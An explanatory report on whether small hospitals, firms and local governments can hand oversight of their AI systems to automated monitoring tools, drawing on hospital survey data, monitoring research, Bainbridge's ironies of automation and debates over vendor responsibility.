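# Can small organisations hand the safety oversight of AI to automated tools?

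## Small organisations that use AI without specialists, and what overseeing it involves

Small hospitals, firms, schools and town halls mostly buy their AI, either as a subscription or as a new feature in software they already use. Someone then has to check that the product works in that organisation and keeps working. A large organisation can assign this to data scientists and a committee, but a small one usually has neither. Software companies now offer small organisations tools that they say will monitor AI systems automatically.

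Iowa Specialty Hospital, a small independent hospital in Belmond, Iowa, is a fair example of a small organisation that uses AI without specialists. Its chief executive, Amy McDaniel, told a round table in early 2026 that AI oversight there "largely sits within our cybersecurity team" and that on policy the hospital was "essentially at square one". Her remarks appear in *Closing the Digital Divide*, a Microsoft-sponsored e-book on rural hospitals from the American Hospital Association. For help, the hospital relies on the University of Iowa's vetting of vendors, and it gets its electronic record system from a larger institution through a programme for small hospitals. Its clinicians use ambient listening software, which records a visit and drafts the clinical note. Epic, which makes the record system, often tries out new features there first because a small site can move quickly.

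Cybersecurity staff know how to find out whether a product leaks data or lets the wrong people in. Whether a risk score is right about patients is a different matter. Suppose a hospital like this one bought a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the records of its inpatients. To judge whether the model was working, the staff would have to know:

- which patients the developer trained and tested it on, and how closely they resemble the hospital's own;
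- how often its warnings turn out to be right, and how many septic patients got no warning;
- whether it does worse for some groups, such as the very old;
- whether nurses and doctors act on the warnings, and whether they would have acted anyway;
- what has changed since installation, such as a new laboratory analyser, a software update or a different mix of patients;
- how the ward would catch sepsis if someone switched the model off.

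The hospital is usually called the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, as distinct from the developer that built it. It is an under-resourced deployer if nobody on its staff is both assigned and trained to evaluate AI systems. A vendor supplies the AI system, the software for overseeing it, or both. The sepsis model is a piece of clinical decision support (CDS), which is software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a patient. Local evaluation means testing an AI system on the deployer's own data and population. Drift is a change in a system's inputs or surroundings after deployment that can make its outputs less accurate. The new laboratory analyser in the list above could cause drift.

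Local evaluation matters because a model that did well elsewhere can do badly at a new site. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on how to evaluate healthcare AI, gives the example of Epic's sepsis model. When outside researchers tested it, it scored 0.63 on a standard measure of how often a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. That is closer to random guessing (0.5) than to a perfect score (1.0). Epic had advertised far better performance, so a hospital that relied on its figure would not have known how poorly the model could perform.

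Rural hospitals are badly placed to check AI tools themselves. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a literature review, found that studies most often mentioned poor-quality and limited data as difficulties, followed by a lack of data science expertise at rural facilities.

### The five oversight tasks

Overseeing an AI system consists of five tasks: defining what counts as failure, detecting it, interpreting the signal, deciding what to do, and being accountable for the result. The sepsis model provides an example of each.

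A sepsis model can fail by missing sick patients or by raising alarms over healthy ones, and a hospital that wants fewer misses generally has to accept more false alarms. To define failure, the hospital must choose a balance between the two. The right balance depends on the ward, because two nurses covering a floor at night can answer only so many alarms. The hospital must also decide what counts as sepsis, since a doctor's diagnosis, a billing code and a set of laboratory criteria will each give a different number of cases.

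Detecting a decline in the AI's performance is the part of oversight most like arithmetic. If one warning in four was correct in the autumn and only one in ten by February, a person or program can detect the drop from a record of warnings and patient outcomes.

The fall has several possible explanations, and the number alone is not enough to distinguish between them. Influenza may have filled the beds with feverish patients who do not have sepsis. An update may have changed the units in which the record system stores a blood test. Or the nurses may have become quicker to respond, so that patients with an early infection get antibiotics at the first warning and never meet the definition of sepsis. Those warnings would be counted as false alarms, even though the model and the nurses did what the hospital hoped for. Interpreting the fall takes someone who knows the ward and can find out what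 the update did.

The hospital then has to decide whether to adjust the alarm setting, press the vendor for a repair, retrain the staff, carry on, or turn the model off. A small organisation may not have all of these options. Grande Ronde Hospital in Oregon receives its record system from a larger institution. Its medical staff president, Aaron Grigg, told the same round table that tools sometimes arrive without any process for local input. When Grande Ronde itself wants a tool, it may need the larger institution's approval.

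The last part of oversight is answering for the result. If a patient dies after the model gave no warning, someone has to explain to the family, the board and perhaps a regulator why the hospital relied on it, and someone has to bear the consequences. Software can record what happened, but it cannot lose a licence or pay damages. The law determines which people and organisations can face these consequences, and it differs from place to place.

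### What a governance dashboard does

Oversight tooling is software that inventories, monitors, tests or documents AI systems. A common form is the governance dashboard, a program that gathers information about all of an organisation's AI systems on one screen. A typical dashboard works through seven steps.

| Step | What the software does | Where a person enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | Lists AI systems with their vendor, version, purpose and risk level; may find some by scanning accounts or network traffic | Confirms what each system is for, names an owner, adds what the scan missed |
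| Logging | Records the inputs, output, time and model version of each run | At set-up, to connect the data |
| Metrics | Computes figures from the logs on a schedule, including statistical tests for drift | Supplies the true outcomes where the records lack them |
| Thresholds | Compares each figure with a limit | Chooses the limit or accepts the vendor's default |
| Alerts | Sends a message when a figure crosses its limit | Reads the message |
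| Tickets | Opens a task, assigns it to someone and tracks whether it is still open | Finds the cause, chooses a response, carries it out |
| Reports | Assembles the history into a document for a board, auditor or regulator | Signs it and answers questions about it |

To illustrate the middle steps with invented numbers, suppose the sepsis model flags 40 patients in one month. Six of them have sepsis, and the model misses two others who have it. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is 6 out of 40, or 15%. The sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model caught, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. If the hospital has set a minimum of 20% for the positive predictive value, the software automatically sends an alert and opens a ticket.

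The counts of six cases caught and two missed came either from a clinician who read the charts or from billing codes that a clerk entered for another purpose. Without outcomes, the dashboard can show that 40 alarms went off but not whether any of them was right. Someone also had to choose the 20% floor. And with only eight real cases in the month, catching five instead of six would lower the sensitivity to about 63%, which may or may not reflect a real change in performance.

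A dashboard can track only the systems in its inventory. Grigg said that staff were already using a lot of "shadow AI", meaning tools the organisation doesn't know about.

Software therefore logs, calculates, compares and sends messages largely unattended, and most of that work is detecting failures. People define what counts as a failure by supplying the outcomes and thresholds. Whoever handles the ticket has to interpret the problem and decide what to do. A dashboard can confirm that somebody closed a ticket, but a busy technician can close one without investigating.

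Experts recommend roughly these tools, along with a good many people. *Advancing Healthcare AI Governance* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 22 governance frameworks for healthcare. Their recurring recommendations for monitoring were a real-time system to log, audit and test the model, checks for shifts in the data and for feedback loops (such as the early antibiotics above), and a way to abort if major errors appear. The frameworks also called for a governance committee of data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and patients. Most were written for large academic medical centres, so Hussein and colleagues proposed a five-level scale whose lowest level suits a small practice.

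Two well-known human tendencies affect oversight wherever the dashboard relies on a person to act. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, so a dashboard with no alerts can look like proof that all is well. Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's response to alarms when most of them turn out not to matter, which makes a dashboard with frequent alerts easy to ignore.

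### How many small deployers check their AI

The best figures come from a yearly survey of American hospitals on information technology. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the 2023 round, with 2,425 hospitals, in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. Of those users, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias, meaning whether they work worse for some groups of patients. Most had not built their models themselves. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal data brief on the same survey, reports that 79% had models from the company that supplied their electronic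 health record.

Hospitals were more likely to evaluate AI locally if they had high operating margins, had their own models or belonged to a larger health system. Nong told McDill that hospitals with fewer resources buy "off the shelf", so they may get a product designed for very different patients. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, her team suggested that hospitals may skip the evaluation because of its cost, because they lack technical capacity or any financial incentive, because they underestimate the harm, or because they believe nobody requires it.

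The federal brief also covers 2024, when 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% monitored it after launch. The 82% is higher than Nong's 61% for 2023 mostly because it includes every hospital that evaluated even a few of its models. Counted that way, the 2023 figure was already 80%. The share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024 for accuracy, and from 44% to 57% for bias. Nong's figures are close to these stricter 2023 figures. In 2024, 58% of hospitals monitored all or most of their models after launch.

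Chang and colleagues also break the results down by type of hospital. The breakdown appears to use the stricter count, since its averages match only that count. In the table below, a critical access hospital is a very small, remote hospital with a special federal status.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI, 2024 | Evaluated accuracy, 2023 | Evaluated accuracy, 2024 | Evaluated bias, 2024 | Monitored after launch, 2024 |
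| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 71% | 63% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 61% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

(The last four columns give shares of the hospitals that used predictive AI.)

Belonging to a health system matters more than size. Small hospitals trail the average by a few points, while independent ones trail it by 20 or more. System members' lead over independent hospitals on accuracy testing also grew from 22 points in 2023 to 35 in 2024, but the rate at critical access hospitals did not change. The most likely explanation is that a small hospital in a system can draw on specialists who work elsewhere, though system members also tend to be richer, and the table cannot separate the two effects.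 "Local" testing also may not have used a hospital's own patients. The question was about data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could truthfully answer yes if headquarters had tested the model on patients in the city.

There are other reasons to think that these figures overstate how much hospitals evaluate their AI. They are self-reported and come from the 51% of hospitals that replied. For each kind of evaluation, between 15% and 21% of respondents did not know whether it had happened, although the typical respondent was the chief information officer, the person best placed to know. Only about 3% to 5% said outright that they had evaluated none of their models, so most of the hospitals outside the 82% are ones whose respondent did not know. A yes also does not show how the hospital evaluated its models. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, an article on interviews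 with 25 health-system executives, reports that 92% evaluate third-party AI products before deployment, but the methods ranged from formal test cases to limited pilots.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. Predictive AI was used by 69%, and generative AI, the kind that writes text, by 77%. The 69% does not indicate a decline from the earlier 71%, because the two analyses treat "don't know" answers differently. The most common application, at 73%, was ambient documentation, the note-drafting software that Iowa Specialty Hospital uses. After adjustment for other characteristics, small critical access hospitals were still 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but Richwine and colleagues found no significant difference in the use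 of generative AI.

It is much less clear whether they check it. The questionnaire for that round, the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), includes questions on whether hospitals evaluate generative AI for accuracy and bias, whether they monitor it, and who is accountable, but the paper covers only adoption, sources and uses. Grigg's worry about ambient notes gives some idea of what checking would involve. After a year and a half with the software, he wanted to see how much of each draft clinicians edit, because a doctor who signs every note unchanged may not be reading them. A dashboard could easily count the edits, but only a person who remembers the visit or has the recording can establish whether an unedited note was correct.

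A $50 billion federal programme for rural health is set to bring many more AI products to rural America, though there is little evidence so far that they improve access to care or patients' health there (Zionts and Tahir, 2026, *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*).

There is less data outside medicine, but it suggests a similar pattern. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official survey of British firms and charities, found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Only 24% of that group had any cybersecurity practices in place to manage its risks. Some of them had not started using AI yet, which explains part of the shortfall. But a firm can secure an AI system without ever checking whether its answers are right, so the share that evaluate performance could well be lower. Very small firms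 do buy in expertise when they see the need. Among micro businesses, those with fewer than ten employees, 44% had an outside cybersecurity provider, up from 39% a year earlier.

*AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) reports a survey of local governments in Pennsylvania, where nearly 90% of the 2,555 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents. It drew 35 replies, mostly from senior staff in places of 5,000 to 20,000 people. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly, and more than a quarter used free personal accounts, which an inventory of the employer's licences would miss. Most had no policy on generative AI. Half named lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible adoption, ahead of budget at 38%. The sample is very small and self-selected, but larger bodies report similar problems. In the Local Government Association's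 survey of British councils, *State of the sector* (2025), 56% cited a lack of staff capabilities and 52% a lack of staff capacity as barriers to deploying AI.

Almost nothing is known about the smallest municipalities. Route Fifty's *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own* (2026) reports that a 2024 survey of American local governments by their managers' association drew 635 responses, 12 of them from municipalities with fewer than 5,000 people. The margin of error for that group is more than 27 percentage points.

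## Four answers to whether tools can take over

Many small organisations run AI that none of their staff are trained to check, and people who have studied the problem disagree about what these organisations should do. Some would hand the checking to software. Some think software is of little use without an expert on site, while others think the expert can work remotely and serve many sites. Others would have the organisation do without the AI, or make developers and regulators responsible for it.

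### Software can do the job

The first argument for software is that small sites would often do no monitoring without it. Even some large hospitals did none until recently. In an interview for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), a chief medical informatics officer at a major academic medical centre recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". The centre decided that "something would be better than nothing" and began checking its models once a year. Software that checks every night would be a clear improvement, and a rural hospital that can't hire a data scientist may still be able to afford a subscription.

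*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the scientific case for more rigorous monitoring. It cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a plan for surveillance after deployment. Where monitoring happens, clinicians mostly do it manually and occasionally, and they look at average performance. By the time they notice a decline, patients may already have been harmed. An average can also hide a decline that affects only one group of patients.

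Dolin and colleagues would replace these occasional checks with a sequence of statistical tests:

1. Compare the patients the model sees now with those from before deployment, and test whether they differ by more than chance would explain. One version of this test needs only the model's inputs, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for outcomes.
2. If something has changed, test whether performance has fallen by more than the hospital can accept. With M₀ for performance before deployment, M₁ for performance now and τ for the largest acceptable drop, the software looks for evidence that M₀ − M₁ > τ.
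3. If it has, find out which groups of patients the decline affects, collect true outcomes for them, and recalibrate the model.

Suppose a model was right about 85% of patients before deployment and the hospital will accept a drop of five percentage points. A fall to 82% is within the limit, but a fall to 76% triggers an alarm if there are enough cases to rule out bad luck. "Statistically valid" means that the test has known error rates. A hospital can set it so that a model still within the limit triggers a false alarm at most 5% of the time. By contrast, nobody knows how often a doctor who looks through some charts once a year makes errors.

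The method has large gaps, most of which Dolin and colleagues point out. The second step needs true outcomes, which are often late, expensive or missing. Someone has to choose τ, which requires a clinical judgement about how much deterioration is acceptable. The framework covers only predictive models, not generative ones such as note-drafting software.

A Stanford team found a way to monitor AI on one task without waiting for outcomes. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), Fang, Johnston and colleagues monitored a commercial product that looks for bleeding in head scans. Five other models also read each scan, and the radiologist can have more confidence in the product's answer when more of them agree with it. The method needs only the scan and the product's answer, so it works on a closed product. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of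 Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the team contrasts this with the usual practice, in which staff label a small number of past cases by hand.

The product misread 592 of the 2,919 scans in the test. At least one of the five models gave a different result on 454 of those. On the other 138, all five made the same mistake as the product, so the monitor missed 23% of the errors. The bleeds in these cases were mostly very faint, or something else in the scan looked like one. Fang and colleagues also found that the drawbacks of flags could outweigh the benefits where bleeds were rare. When 5% of scans showed a bleed, flagging the product's all-clear results produced false alarms in 1.4% of cases and improved accuracy by only 0.41%. A small hospital could buy such a monitor but would struggle to build one, because the full training set had 18,370 labelled scans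 and expert radiologists helped to set the thresholds.

Software can also monitor AI agents more closely than people can monitor a colleague. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that continuous monitoring is neither practical nor socially acceptable for human workers, but is feasible for AI agents, which leave extensive logs of what they did. They were writing about laboratories that use AI to do AI research. A small firm would have the same advantage only if its vendor let it see the logs. Chan and colleagues also list ways automation could make oversight worse, including that people lose the hands-on understanding they need to spot errors.

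Human checking is a weaker alternative than it sounds. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This is a reason to doubt that adding a person always helps, though it isn't direct evidence about supervising an AI system for months. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that expert reviewers are expensive and can disagree about what counts as correct, and recommends using them selectively. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* similarly proposes that hospitals use automated checks, some of them by other language models, to screen everything and have people review only the flagged cases.

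Some executives go further. In Bam, Kappen and Goldsack's article *The Missing Middle of Healthcare AI*, Justin Norden, who runs the company Qualified Health, argues that governance by standing committees and periodic reviews "doesn't work for AI" because the systems and their surroundings keep changing. But he still wants someone to be able to inspect the source data and the system's reasoning, and all the researchers cited above keep some work for people, such as choosing τ or reading the flagged scans. A vendor that offers a monitor to a hospital with nobody to do this work is claiming more for automation than Norden or the researchers do.

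### Software needs an expert on site

The best-known argument against leaving untrained people in charge of an automated system comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that engineers often see the human operator as unreliable and try to design the operator out by automating what they can. This leaves the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", mainly watching for malfunctions and taking over when one occurs.

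These tasks are hard, and automation removes the practice that would prepare someone for them. Operators who used to run the plant by hand gradually lose the skill. They also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves, which develops only through use and feedback. Yet they take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average.

Watching is no easier. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this part, which supports the case for software. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes require operators to keep a written log so that they stay attentive, but Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The technician who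 closes a dashboard's tickets without investigating is doing much the same thing.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to intervene.

Bainbridge worried that experts would lose their skills, but the staff of an under-resourced deployer never had the relevant ones. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack that experience. The staff of a small hospital that buys a sepsis model together with a tool to monitor it are already in the position of those later generations. However, a plant operator may have only seconds to act, while a hospital whose model is slowly getting worse usually has days or weeks and can call someone for help.

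Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 people about current practice in hospitals: ten in clinical informatics (the field that manages clinical data and software), five specialists in the law or ethics of AI, three clinicians and three computer scientists. Nearly all talked about models getting worse over time or problems in the underlying data. None described a well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI, even at large academic centres that build their own models. Most monitoring was ad hoc, and people tended to discover failures by chance. One computer scientist remembered a non-AI hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher said the data made no sense.

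Owens and colleagues describe a "responsibility vacuum" in which several professions help to introduce an AI tool but nobody has the job of maintaining it. One computer scientist didn't think this work should fall to machine learning researchers, and thought hospital IT teams were too burdened by old software to take it on. That leaves the doctor who uses the tool, which a legal expert compared to taking every player off a football pitch except the goalkeeper. Hospitals may also have a reason not to look for harms, since institutions are not always liable for those they didn't know about. Owens and colleagues argue that some of the neglect is "strategic ignorance".

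Some failures are hard for either software or staff to find. One interviewee imagined a tool that worked badly for middle-aged Muslim women. One nurse might see it fail for one patient, another might see it fail months later, and each would take it for a one-off. To notice the pattern, a hospital needs people who recognise the failures they see and a way to combine their observations. In its advice on monitoring, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement similarly says that watching how clinicians use a tool can reveal workarounds and alert fatigue that performance statistics would miss.

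The study is small, and its participants came through personal contacts, academic websites and recommendations from other participants. They all did some academic research, so the study has little direct evidence about rural hospitals. It also doesn't entirely support the case for local expertise, because these institutions had plenty of experts and the monitoring still didn't get done. Having experts on site evidently isn't enough unless someone is assigned the monitoring and given time to do it.

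The best recent survey of the research is *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied without pooling the results. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026, found 1,214 records and kept 18 studies. They concluded that monitoring was more actionable when hospitals linked it to ways of correcting problems, to governance structures and to local capacity to interpret signals and act on them.

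Several of the 18 studies show why a signal needs interpreting. In one, a model kept ranking patients in roughly the right order while its risk estimates became less accurate, so a hospital that tracked only the ranking would have missed the problem. Another examined feedback loops, such as when a sepsis model's good warning leads to early antibiotics, which then make the warning look false. It showed that retraining a model on such outcomes could do harm. The studies also describe staff responding to faults by changing the rules that sent scans to the AI, having a senior doctor read images a second time, tracing errors to their cause and, in one case, replacing the model.

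This evidence is only suggestive. El Arab and colleagues found few studies of live monitoring, mostly from high-income settings and disproportionately about radiology, and no trials comparing one monitoring arrangement with another. We can learn from their review what tends to accompany functioning monitoring, but not how much worse a hospital would do with the same monitor and none of those accompaniments.

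Expertise also has to come with authority. In their framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that overseers need enough understanding to recognise when to step in and enough control to do it. A doctor at Grande Ronde Hospital might see that a tool was failing but still need the larger institution that supplies the record system to change the tool. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally reviews the AI but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to challenge it. It recommends testing whether reviewers have these things before counting their approval as a safeguard.

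Official guidance in the United States mostly assumes that hospitals can oversee AI themselves. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend that each organisation set up a multidisciplinary governance committee, validate AI systems on local patients before deployment and monitor them continuously afterwards. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary on their advice, notes that the advice leaves many details to each organisation. AHRQ, the federal agency for healthcare research and quality, acknowledges that hospitals differ in size and resources but tells all of them to build the capacity to manage AI.

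One of the informaticists that Owens and colleagues interviewed suggested a more specific model, the American hospital laboratory. These laboratories must check even FDA-approved tests locally, undergo inspections and appoint a director who is the single point of contact and can delegate some of the work. Applied to AI, this model would fill the responsibility vacuum with a named person, though a small hospital would still have to find someone with the right skills.

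### The expert can be somewhere else

A small organisation does not have to choose between a tool and an expert if the expert can work off site. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers that several people and organisations can share. A radiologist who corrects an AI-drafted report is doing real-time oversight. A developer who tracks the system's performance over many cases and retrains it is doing systemic oversight. In the third layer, a compliance officer enforces legal or contractual duties. Only the radiologist needs to be close to the patient's case. The scarce statistical skills are needed mostly for systemic oversight, which could be done from another city because it uses data collected over days or weeks.

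Sharing an analyst would also help with the lack of practice Bainbridge described. A technician at one rural hospital might see a model fail once in three years, but at that rate an analyst who looks after forty hospitals could see about 13 failures a year. Bainbridge warned that a senior person called in when a machine goes wrong would be no use without regular practice, which a shared expert would get from the other sites.

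Some evaluations are too big for a small hospital to run. Scientific American describes a study at Yale Medicine that compared six early warning systems, which alert clinicians when a patient is likely to get worse quickly. The analysis took a supercomputer several days, and the six products differed hugely in performance. Every hospital would benefit from the results, but it would make little sense for each one to repeat the work. Hospitals would still need some check of their own, because the product that did best at Yale might not do best in a town of 4,000 people.

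Pooling could also reveal patterns that one nurse can't see. If a tool fails for a small group of patients, ten hospitals together will have enough cases to analyse long before any one of them does.

Organisations already share expertise in other fields. Small firms buy managed detection and response (MDR), in which an outside company's analysts watch their security tools around the clock. Iowa Specialty Hospital relies on the University of Iowa to vet vendors. Independent hospitals, which have no parent organisation to turn to, evaluate their AI far less often than members of health systems. Researchers are working on federated monitoring, which would let hospitals compare how a model performs without sharing patients' records.

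Groups that represent or advise hospitals want more outside help for those with few resources. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asks federal agencies to work together on training, technical assistance and possibly grants for hospitals that lack the staff to govern AI. Bam and colleagues, who work at the Digital Medicine Society, write that smaller organisations are often left to work things out for themselves. The society plans to publish local validation guides, escalation protocols and standard contract terms that any hospital could use. These documents would save effort, but a hospital would still need someone able to carry out the validation.

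The weakness of remote oversight is that the expert doesn't know the ward. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually run plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A remote analyst can see that a sepsis model's false alarms have doubled, but has to ask someone who was there to find out that the laboratory changed its analyser on Tuesday. So a shared service still needs a local contact who can answer questions and has the authority to switch the model off. Supporters are relying on a nurse manager with no training in AI to do this. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for dividing up the work, but they don't test whether this division works at a site that small.

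### If you can't oversee it, don't use it

Bainbridge argued that only a reliable automatic response would suffice in plants where a failure could unfold within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Bam and colleagues apply a similar rule to hospitals: "If we cannot demonstrate that a model works for our patients", they write, "we should not deploy it." They suggest starting with common, lower-risk uses, which they would still monitor, and moving on to clinical decision support after those have gone well.

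*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that for some systems there is a more fundamental problem than a shortage of staff: real oversight takes up the time and expertise that the AI was meant to free. With a narrow tool, an officer can judge whether the output makes sense in the wider context without repeating the tool's work. But general-purpose AI takes over the analysis itself. An officer who wants to be sure that an AI summary of 300 witness statements has left nothing out has to read them all, so the summary saves no time. The argument is strongest where every output must be right. A council that uses AI to sort routine enquiries could check one in twenty and still save most of the time.

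Refusing could deprive patients of tools that would help them, and the hospitals least able to oversee AI tend to have the fewest specialists of any kind. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* reports that 56% of rural hospitals use predictive AI, compared with 81% of urban ones. In its letter to the FDA, the association attributes part of this gap to oversight, saying that many hospitals without the staff for governance and measurement have not deployed AI tools. In effect, some small hospitals already follow this advice. How much their patients lose depends on whether the tools work there, and there is little evidence on that for rural sites.

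Others would keep the AI but give the job of overseeing it to someone better able to do it. When the FDA asked how it should monitor AI medical devices in use, it received more than 100 comments, and MedTech Dive reports that hospitals and medical groups thought manufacturers should do the monitoring. The American College of Surgeons wanted vendors to be responsible instead of surgeons and other clinicians. The hospital association argues in its letter that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell", partly because hospitals can't see how the tools work. It asks for standards that specify performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation, and what vendors must tell their customers. The Stanford brief also suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to monitor their products.

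Gaube and colleagues supply a moral argument for moving the duty. Badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm they are unable to prevent, and it can create an illusion of control. Ben Green of the University of Michigan has criticised laws that mandate human oversight on similar grounds.

Manufacturers disagree. AdvaMed, which represents device companies, told the FDA that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" and that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves after release, may not need monitoring at all. The second argument is weak because changes around a model cause drift, which can make even a locked model less accurate.

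The hospitals' own proposal also has a gap. The association asked the FDA to exempt clinical decision support and administrative tools from the new standards, arguing that the law already excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device if a clinician independently reviews the recommendations. The safety of those products would again depend on a busy doctor at the point of care, whom the legal expert compared to a goalkeeper. A rural hospital's sepsis model could be one of these products, depending on how the law classifies it.

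### What the disagreement turns on

Most of these writers agree that AI systems need watching after deployment and that software should do some of it. Their views differ on six questions.

- What can tools detect at a small site? Statistical tests need cases, and a hospital with eight sepsis patients a month doesn't have many. If a serious decline can go unnoticed for a year, the case for software alone is much weaker, and so is the case for an expert who depends on the same data.
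- Do people catch the tools' errors? Anyone who wants a human in charge, on site or remote, assumes that they do so often enough to be worth the cost.
- Can a small staff handle the alarms? A monitor that is right one time in ten might suit a large team and overwhelm two night nurses.
- Can AI interpret signals as well as detect them? An AI agent that could work out that a software update had changed the units of a blood test would be doing what Bainbridge thought designers would have to leave to people. The need for a human expert, local or shared, would then shrink.
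- Can small deployers trust vendors? Both those who would buy a monitor and leave it running and those who would make vendors do the monitoring have to assume that a company will report faults in products it sells.
- Who is answerable when an AI system causes harm and the monitor missed it? It could be the hospital, the maker of the AI, the maker of the monitor or the clinician who relied on them. If the law holds the hospital responsible whatever it has bought, then handing over the work does not hand over the risk.

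## What monitoring software can detect at a small site

Monitoring software can check an AI system in three main ways. It can count how often the system raises an alert, compare its input data with data from an earlier period, or compare its outputs with patients' outcomes. Counting alerts requires only a log. Comparing outputs with outcomes is the most direct test of whether the system still works, but it requires confirmed cases, and a small hospital may have only a handful each month. Software at a small site is therefore much better at detecting a completely broken alert than a model that has become moderately worse.

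| Check | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert counts | A log of alerts | An alert that stops, floods the ward or changes its usual rate | A fault present since installation; a model that flags the usual number of patients but the wrong ones |
| Input drift | Inputs from now and from a reference period | New kinds of patients, new equipment, changed units or codes | A change in what the same inputs mean for a patient; whether a change does any harm |
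| Performance | Confirmed outcomes | A fall in accuracy, whatever the cause | Recent problems, if outcomes arrive late; moderate falls, if cases are few |

### How broken alerts come to light

The best record of how failures are discovered covers ordinary clinical alerts, which follow if-then rules and don't learn from data. It is still relevant to AI because a sepsis model's warning reaches the nurse through the same laboratory codes, drug lists and display rules.

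*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The first involved amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. The hospital's record system reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients weren't due a reminder for a year, so at first the fault had no effect. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as patients with the old code came off the drug and others started it under the new code.

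In February 2013 Wright happened to use this reminder in a demonstration of the system, and it didn't appear. The hospital fixed the fault the next day, more than three years after it began. From the reminder's normal rate, the team estimated that it should have fired 33,293 times in that period, but it had fired 23,519 times.

The team then graphed all 201 active alerts. One, which suggested lead tests for two-year-olds, had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. Somebody, perhaps meaning to edit a different rule, had added conditions about gender and smoking but left the values blank, so no child could meet them. The fault lasted 850 days and suppressed an estimated 176,708 alerts. The number of children who missed a reminder was far smaller, because the same alert can fire several times in one visit. Even with full access to the system, the team had to restore old backup tapes to find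 the cause, because the staff's change log had no entry for the edit and the automatic audit log was faulty.

The other two failures produced too many alerts, and people noticed them quickly. After a software upgrade, the system suggested a mammogram and a Pap smear for a healthy two-month-old boy. Many users complained at once, and the hospital fixed the problem within days. In the last case, a drug classification service broke after a server restart, and the system began recommending drugs such as aspirin to patients who already took them. Users reported this almost immediately, but finding and repairing the cause took 19 days.

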